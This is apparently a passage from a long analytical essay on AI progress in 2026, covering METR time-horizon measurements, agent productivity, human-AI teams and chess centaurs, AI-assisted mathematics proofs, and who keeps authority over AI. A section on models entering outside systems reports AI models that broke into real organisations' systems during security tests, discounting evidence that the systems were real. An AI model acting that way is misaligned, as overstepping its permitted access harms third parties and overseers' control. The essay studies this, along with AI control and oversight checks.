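An AI agent's failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks rather than spread randomly. METR examined how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes performed on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help with only about a third of the tasks, and only if someone could recognise a successful attempt.

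Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. Few employers would accept that rate. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that is too far from the data to be trusted. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so Marcus's objection applies more to how capable AI is today than to how fast it is improving.

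### A trend that got steeper

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days.

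Some of this steepening came from the change of tasks, which lowered the early points on the trend line and raised the later ones. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11% (to 320 minutes). However, the doubling time on the old tasks was already 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the revision can't explain all of the steepening.

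METR made another correction in March, after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curves. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

Two re-analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 131 days, an error that large would shift any forecast by about five months. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which has not been tested.

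Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. This may have made progress in those years look faster than it was, but it can't explain the rapid growth since.

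Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. The table extends each trend from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, which is roughly METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, from 2019 to 2025 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 131 days, since 2023 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 89 days, since 2024 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |

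All three trends are exponential, so task length keeps multiplying but never becomes infinite. It would become infinite on a *hyperbolic* curve where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 2. If the first doubling after May 2026 took 131 days, the next ones would take 66, 33, 16 and so on, and task length would become infinite after 262 days, in January 2027. Both curves would reach 32 hours after the first doubling, so it would take a while to tell them apart, even with accurate measurements.

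Kwa and colleagues tested both an exponential and a hyperbola and found that the exponential fitted much better. But their data ended in March 2025, before most of the steepening. A hyperbola would produce doubling times that keep shrinking. A single change of pace would look similar for a year or two, for instance if companies had found a better training method in 2024 and then improved at a new steady rate.

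### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find where an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

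There are too few long tasks to estimate long horizons precisely. As a rough calculation, suppose an AI solves about half of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more. The standard error is then about 9 percentage points. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only about 10 points, from 50% to 40%. Luck in the choice of tasks could therefore nearly double or nearly halve the estimated horizon. The human times for these tasks are also uncertain, because METR had people complete only 5 of the 31 and estimated the others.

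The 80% horizon can still be measured, since the best models fail a fifth of much shorter tasks. It was about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. Longer tests would be better, but someone has to spend a month on a month-long task, and the AI may have improved by the time they finish.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models' ability is still growing exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but they did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests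 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A plausible cause of the weakness in judgement is that developers can train models most intensively on work that a program can check, which may also inflate the Epoch Capabilities Index. The weakness could therefore persist while the time horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

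Even METR's original tasks are easier in several ways than a job that takes a person equally long. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on differences that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves:

- A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for judgement.
- The AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require it to be careful with limited resources.
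- Few tasks punish a single mistake severely.

Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers is too strong, because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. But METR also says that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

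The human times also come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project could often finish much sooner, so an 8-hour horizon is well under a day's work for an experienced employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, covers real work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. Between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

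In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart misleads people about ordinary work. He calculates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he says the gap is growing.

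Whether it is growing depends on the success rate one chooses. Treating each of OpenAI's two ranges as a task of middling length and drawing METR's kind of curve through the results gives these rough horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents have become much more likely to complete hard tasks but only slightly more reliable on easy ones. But each curve is based on only two data points. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they began delegating harder work, the true improvement was larger than measured.

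A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

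The best check from outside the AI companies is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In the first results, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, when METR already put GPT-5's time horizon at more than two hours. Anyone who treated that horizon as a measure of paid work would have greatly overestimated how many of these projects agents could complete.

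Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence against the view that AI is improving only on well-defined software puzzles. Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost six projects in ten. Freelance projects are also better defined than most jobs, because they come with a brief and end with a finished product. A freelancer can complete one without knowing a company's history or persuading colleagues to change their plans.

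### Speed and parallel copies

METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code quickly and take fewer steps, because they look up less and can often write a whole program in one go. METR gives no single figure, since speed depends on which company runs the model and how engineers set up the agent. In Vinge's terms, working faster is evidence only of weak superhumanity.

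Companies can also run many agents at once. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in the series, reported 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every day of human work in its research organisation. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November report, gives a later figure of 5.7 per researcher. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and more than a tenth at least sixteen.

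Extra copies of an AI can't by themselves make up for a short time horizon. To METR, a long task is one like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could solve one each. Sixteen agents that all lose track of the work after two hours will not finish a job that requires a month of connected steps, unless someone can divide it into short pieces and fit the results together.

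Agent-workdays also overstate how much more research gets done, because some of that time goes on failed attempts and some on watching training runs. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep their coding agents for three months. If they judged this correctly, 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That is a large gain, but far smaller than 5.7 extra workdays per person would suggest.

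### What the work costs

Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is much faster than Epoch's average, so relying on one test can overstate the trend.

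Companies have not used less AI as it has become cheaper. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and those of the heaviest-using tenth of researchers cost at least $23,000. As prices fall, people give AI harder tasks and pay for more attempts. A time horizon leaves this out because it doesn't specify how much the AI may spend.

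In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people and an AI, working separately, would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets the AI would achieve more than people, and on larger budgets it would achieve less.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes roughly 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. It then let the agents spend more than $10,000 each, mostly on computing power for experiments.

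The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. At METR's rate, people could have achieved a gain of about 4% with $10,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR checked them. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People had already put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the project.

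Running a good agent a hundred times at its most profitable budget doesn't work, according to METR, because the agents find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those at low cost, and another agent of the same kind then finds little left to improve. The contest's maintainer said most of the agents' ideas only adjusted settings, though he admired one of GPT-5.5's.

These results are already old by the field's standards. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and stronger models have followed. The experiment is most useful as a method for measuring whether AI is worth its cost on a problem that people have already worked on for a long time. There would be no expenditure horizon if an agent did better than people at every budget, because the two cost curves would never cross. METR notes that this would amount to automated AI research by many definitions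 if it held across the field.

### Who directs the longer tasks

As AI becomes able to do longer tasks, both scenarios come closer, so a time horizon of a month would fit either. An AI could hardly take control without being able to pursue a plan for weeks, and it would need the same ability to carry out a project that an architect had described in a few sentences. METR also warns that its time horizons measure how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI can work unsupervised.

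Figures on human intervention are more informative. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Both findings are consistent with people and agents working together. If agents began finishing most long tasks without help, that might mean they no longer needed correcting, or that people had stopped checking their work.

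Speed makes the second possibility more likely. A researcher with 16 agents, each working three times as fast as a person, receives 48 hours' worth of human work every hour. To review all of it as it arrives, the researcher could spend only 75 seconds on each hour's worth. The researcher has to rely on samples, automatic tests or other AI systems, so control depends on how good those checks are.

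Researchers could extend METR's cost curves to test whether it is still worth paying people to work with AI. Besides the curves for people alone and AI alone, they could measure one for people who use AI. As long as this third curve stayed above the one for AI alone, companies would have a financial reason to keep people involved. If the two met, the only remaining reasons would be rules or caution. METR has not yet measured the third curve, which would require an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI. METR expects such an experiment to be difficult to organise but very informative.

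## What people still add and what they still decide

METR has no cost curve yet for people who use AI, but researchers in other fields have often compared people, machines and mixed teams on the same task. These comparisons are the best evidence on whether people still add anything once a machine is good at the work. Who is in charge is a separate question, because someone who adds nothing to the work can still decide whether it goes ahead.

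*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, in which the two together do better than either alone. If a person scores 60 on a test, an AI scores 80, and the two together score 75, the person has gained 15 points but the AI would have scored higher alone. Like uplift, augmentation doesn't show that the person improves on what the AI can do alone, so the collaboration scenario needs synergy.

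### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of human-machine teams. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 1998 match in León, Spain, in which the former world champion Garry Kasparov and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could both consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the León match ended 3–3 because the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No computer played alone, so the match is evidence only that AI can narrow the gap between two people.

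A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Human-computer teams beat even the strongest machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once. Kasparov thinks they won because their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into positions made up for their opponents' greater chess knowledge and computing power. This fits Engelbart's view that people need new ways of working to get the full benefit of better tools.

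According to *Modeling the Centaur*, players in these tournaments said they could tell where they were better than their program, even though it was superhuman overall. (A "centaur" is a human-machine chess team.) The size of their advantage is less certain. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to analyse 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers alone. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by average error size. The second ranking may be unfair to the teams, because many of the best computer performances came from matches with more thinking time than the teams had.

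The advantage did not last. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human partner often decided which program to follow when two disagreed. This stopped helping once programs became strong enough. In one large freestyle tournament in 2017, a computer playing alone came first and the best human-machine team came third. Researchers later combined up to ten AI systems that played in different styles, starting from DeepMind's AlphaZero. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, but a program chose between the styles.

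In correspondence chess, players may use any program and can think about a move for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards recalls that he could still win in 2017 by finding moves that programs had overlooked. Against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov, he prepared a bishop move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Its strength became clear only several moves later, further ahead than a quick computer search would look. Such chances became very rare after programs began using neural networks to judge positions.

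Edwards scored two wins and fourteen draws to win the world championship that ended in 2022. According to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games of the final produced one ordinary win. In one of his draws, Edwards spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. He believed he could force the pawn one square further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw.

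People may keep their advantage longer in other fields than they did in chess. Chess games without mistakes usually end in a draw, so a human partner can improve very little on a program that plays almost perfectly, whereas research has no such limit. Chess also has a fixed aim, while an architect has to find out what the client wants. Chess is still a warning, though, because machines also learned to choose between machines, which had been the human partner's job.

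### Experiments in other fields

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online. To compare results across different tasks, they used *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the human-AI team did better.

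| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
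| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first row means that the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. The second means that it did better than only about 41% of results from whichever partner was stronger. So these experiments found plenty of augmentation but, on average, no synergy. The second comparison is slightly biased against the team, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, one of them will score higher partly by luck, and the team is compared with that higher score.

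Two experiments with the same design help explain the difference between the third and fourth rows. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In the other, they classified pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If their mistakes on the birds were independent, either the person or the AI would be right about 95% of the time, so the teams came close to the best possible result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On that account, people who spot fake reviews only slightly better than chance can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

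Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference. Dividing the work might help more. In most of the experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the last word. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task, and their average effect of 0.22 was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. Creating content may be easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI. The FACET ranking of translations, in which machine drafts corrected by people did best, fits this pattern.

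Nearly all of these experiments predate the language models that people use today, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, each of those tasks has moved from the third row of the table towards the fourth.

A 2024 trial in medicine found something similar. Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers may have written better prompts than the doctors did, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the trial illustrates that people can gain little from using a machine that outperforms them.

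Trials in forecasting and office work have mostly measured how much AI helps people. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that AI assistants made people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate. In a 2025 study of 776 Procter & Gamble employees, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. Neither result shows that the people improved on what the AI could have done alone.

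### Developers who will not work without AI

Even augmentation is becoming hard to measure. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR had experienced software developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they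 held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, while AI cuts the other two from 20 hours each to 2. AI would then reduce the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the trial will show no saving.

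The lower pay in the second trial, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made developers more selective too. Task times were also hard to measure because people often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Researchers could also give the fixed tasks to an AI working alone. Neither trial tested AI alone, so METR's results don't show whether the developers are still improving the AI's work. Their reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they depend on it, which is compatible with both collaboration and dominance.

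### Who did what in the mathematics of 2026

The division of work between people and AI is clearer in mathematics, because several of the year's proofs came with some account of how they were produced. Three cases from the autumn of 2026 differ mainly in where the ideas came from.

The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a solution can "blow up", forming a mathematical singularity where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes about 10,000 autonomous AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

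OpenAI began the project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the problems. It set a new model to work on all the open ones. The agents worked in groups and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, about a hundred of them started with the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out viscosity, and found a blowup there after roughly 50 hours. This persuaded OpenAI that the harder problem was within reach. The effort took 88 hours in total and would have cost a customer about $15 million.

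People chose the problems and passed ideas between groups of agents. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff to a bumblebee carrying pollen. It is unclear how much passing ideas along helped, and OpenAI would have to repeat the run without it to find out. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster recalls that OpenAI first described the human input as very small, and that he learned only in later conversations that a whole team had been involved.

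The staff could direct the search and check the result with the proof-checking program Lean, but they could not follow most of the work in between. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight every second, and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models write. That is roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read.

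In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that mathematicians have found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the finished 166-page proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic who worked with him privately, provide the second case. They announced their own blowup results for several fluid equations just before OpenAI's. Their strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Terence Tao (2026) explains it as building a solution in layers. Each layer adds a small, fine ripple to the flow, and the larger motion amplifies the ripple until it dominates, in time for the next layer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved this only with rough outside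 forces, and Buckmaster and Alpöge used several language models to extend it to smooth ones. They spent the next few weeks trying to make the AI's arguments readable, but outside pressure led them to release the work before they finished. Buckmaster apologised for the poor presentation, especially of the Euler paper.

In November they removed the outside force. For the Euler equations, they and Matei Coiculescu wrote a human-readable proof with heavy AI assistance. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the month's results by how well people have digested them and puts this one first.

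The two efforts may not be entirely separate. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied using their prompts or proofs. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* adds that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Either way, the human contribution includes people whose published ideas the agents could read or had learned from in training.

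The third case comes from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying them.

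Human mathematicians supplied the strategy for the blowup proofs with smooth forces, but not the main ideas for the spanning-tree method. Klainerman argues that this leaves mathematicians with the most important part of their job, which is to decide which questions matter and develop concepts that make the answers illuminating. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but Évariste Galois later transformed algebra by explaining why no such formula exists, connecting the question to symmetry.

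Klainerman also thinks OpenAI chose its problem badly, because the blowup it found is too artificial to teach us much about real fluids. He would prefer a proof that fluids behave well except in rare circumstances. His preference is a judgement about what is worth knowing, which a proof-checker cannot make. But AI may learn to make such judgements too. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. One test would be to count how often mathematicians use concepts introduced by an AI to solve other problems. If that became common, Klainerman's division of labour would be harder to defend.

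### Contribution and authority

Contributing to work and having authority over it can come apart in both directions, as these examples illustrate.

| | People have the final say | People do not have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| **People contribute a lot** | An architect designs a building with AI and decides what to build | A courier does all the driving but must follow an algorithm's orders |
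| **People contribute little** | Scientists check an AI's discovery and decide whether to publish it | An official signs an AI's decisions without being able to refuse |

Chess belongs in the lower left of the table. Hardly anyone can help a top program find better moves, but people still decide what the programs are for. The organisers of one computer championship make the programs start from risky, unbalanced openings because otherwise too many games would be draws.

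The experiments on teams suggest why decisions might pass to AI anyway as it contributes more. People had the final say in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. When the AI was better than the person, giving the person the final say lowered the team's performance. In the hotel-review experiment, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 69%. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to regain those four percentage points by letting the AI decide. It would keep people in charge only if it had another reason to, such as safety, the law or its customers' trust.

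It also matters which people have authority. After 25 winners of the Fields Medal complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians, OpenAI set up an independent group to advise on reviewing and sharing new results. NPR reports that the group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them. Klainerman wants the researchers responsible for a piece of work to set its goals, judge its significance and answer for it. Many mathematicians feel that a company is making choices for their whole field. Vinge's worry about a "sinister elite" describes this loss of control to other people better than the dominance scenario does.

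### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give up authority to AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, both argued for keeping people in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

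Amodei's distinction works well for cars, because the passenger chooses the destination and can take another car next time. It is harder to apply to an AI that allocates hospital beds or drafts a government's budget. Each of these is a task, but gradual disempowerment could happen if AI took on enough of them to decide much of how a society runs, without anyone having voted to let it govern.

People who expect a handover argue that if an AI reliably makes better decisions than people do, overruling it will lose money and sometimes lives. The team experiments partly support this argument, but their tasks had correct answers that researchers could use to score everyone. Many political decisions have no correct answer because people disagree about what they want. A more accurate AI can help them see the consequences of each choice, but it can't establish whose interests should come first.

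Developers have written rules about oversight for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally gives priority to safety when Claude's aims conflict, and defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight. In September Microsoft published a draft code that would require its models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

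Such rules are meant to prevent an AI from taking control against people's wishes. They do much less to prevent people from handing over control, whether deliberately or by gradual drift, because a perfectly obedient AI would also accept authority that its overseers chose to give it. Limits on what people may delegate would have to come from laws or companies' own policies.

### Models that entered outside systems

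The rules also work only if models follow them under pressure. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had also entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Observers disagree about what this means.

On one reading, engineers set up the tests badly. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that keeping software isolated is routine. He and his colleagues designed a system that lets people work on confidential health-service data behind two layers of firewalls, and Britain's financial regulator has tested trading programs in isolation for years. Marcus similarly said that OpenAI's case would not have happened with the company's ordinary safeguards switched on.

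The other reading, in the newsletter Telling the Future, is that AI is becoming difficult to control. The newsletter cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. It also repeats Amodei's warning that a more capable group of agents might have compromised the banking system instead of one company's software.

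The number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how often models behaved well. Anthropic's research and engineering agents alone made more than a billion decisions in August, so even 50,000 incidents could be a tiny fraction of what AI agents did. But a low rate is only partly reassuring, because one incident could do great damage.

Both readings can be true, because bad configuration explains how the models got out but not why they carried on. In Anthropic's cases, the models' instructions described the test as a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that they were entering real systems. It called this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide it. Better isolation would have prevented the harm but would not have corrected the behaviour.

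An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could put a model in a securely isolated copy of the internet, tell it that everything is simulated, and then let it come across increasingly clear signs that it has reached a real company. If the model stops and reports the problem, it is mainly the test conditions that need improving. If it continues even when the signs are obvious, it has a fault that firewalls can contain but not correct. However, a capable model might guess that this is also a test.

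Neither reading implies that authority has passed to AI. The models broke limits that people had set, but people could still stop the tests, investigate and change the rules. The dominance scenario would require AI to keep control, or people to stop trying to take it back.

### When authority has passed to AI

A reasonable definition is that authority over a kind of decision has passed to AI when people can no longer change the outcome in practice, whatever the rules say. Counting how many decisions AI makes would miss this. A thermostat makes thousands of decisions, but anyone in the room can turn it down. Four checks would come closer:

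- **Refusal:** do reviewers stop bad proposals, or approve nearly everything?
- **Reversal:** can people undo a decision before it does serious harm?
- **Withdrawal:** can the organisation keep working if it switches the AI off?
- **Permission:** do people decide what the AI may do next, or do AI systems grant new powers to one another?

The first check needs an experiment, because a high approval rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that the reviewers aren't reading. A manager could secretly add 50 proposals with serious faults and count how many the reviewers stop. Stopping 45 would show that they still exercise judgement, while stopping only two would show that their approval is a formality. The faults would have to be as subtle as those a capable AI might produce, and such faults become harder to create as AI gets better than its reviewers.

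An organisation could test whether it can withdraw an AI by switching it off for a few days, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. Failing this test would not by itself mean that the AI was in charge, since an organisation can depend on something that makes no decisions, as a modern city depends on electricity. But a threat to switch off the AI has little force if the organisation cannot function without it. The danger is greatest where an organisation fails several checks at once, for instance when its reviewers approve everything, its decisions take effect within seconds, and nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

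Permission matters most in the long run, because whoever controls it can change the answers to the other three. People could let an AI run a factory for years and keep their authority, as long as they could still narrow its powers and it couldn't widen them itself. If AI systems set the limits on other AI systems, and people had no practical way to reject those decisions, authority would have passed to AI even if every system had behaved as its developers intended.

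## Does the economy show it?

A machine that could do most human work would let an economy produce far more with the same number of people, so a singularity should eventually raise output per hour worked. Building AI affects economic data sooner than using it does. Spending on computers raises investment as soon as companies buy them, even if the computers never do anything useful. The gains from using AI arrive only after businesses have adopted it and reorganised around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take a long time.

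In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist Nordhaus worked out what those gains would look like. He puts the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. Unlike Vinge's definition, his depends only on output.

### Two routes to runaway growth

Nordhaus begins with the point that people need food as well as information, and that most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Cheap computing can therefore speed up the whole economy only if people can easily use it in place of other things. As in Whitfill and Wu's study of researchers and computers, this depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more information as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises, and if it is below 1, that share shrinks.

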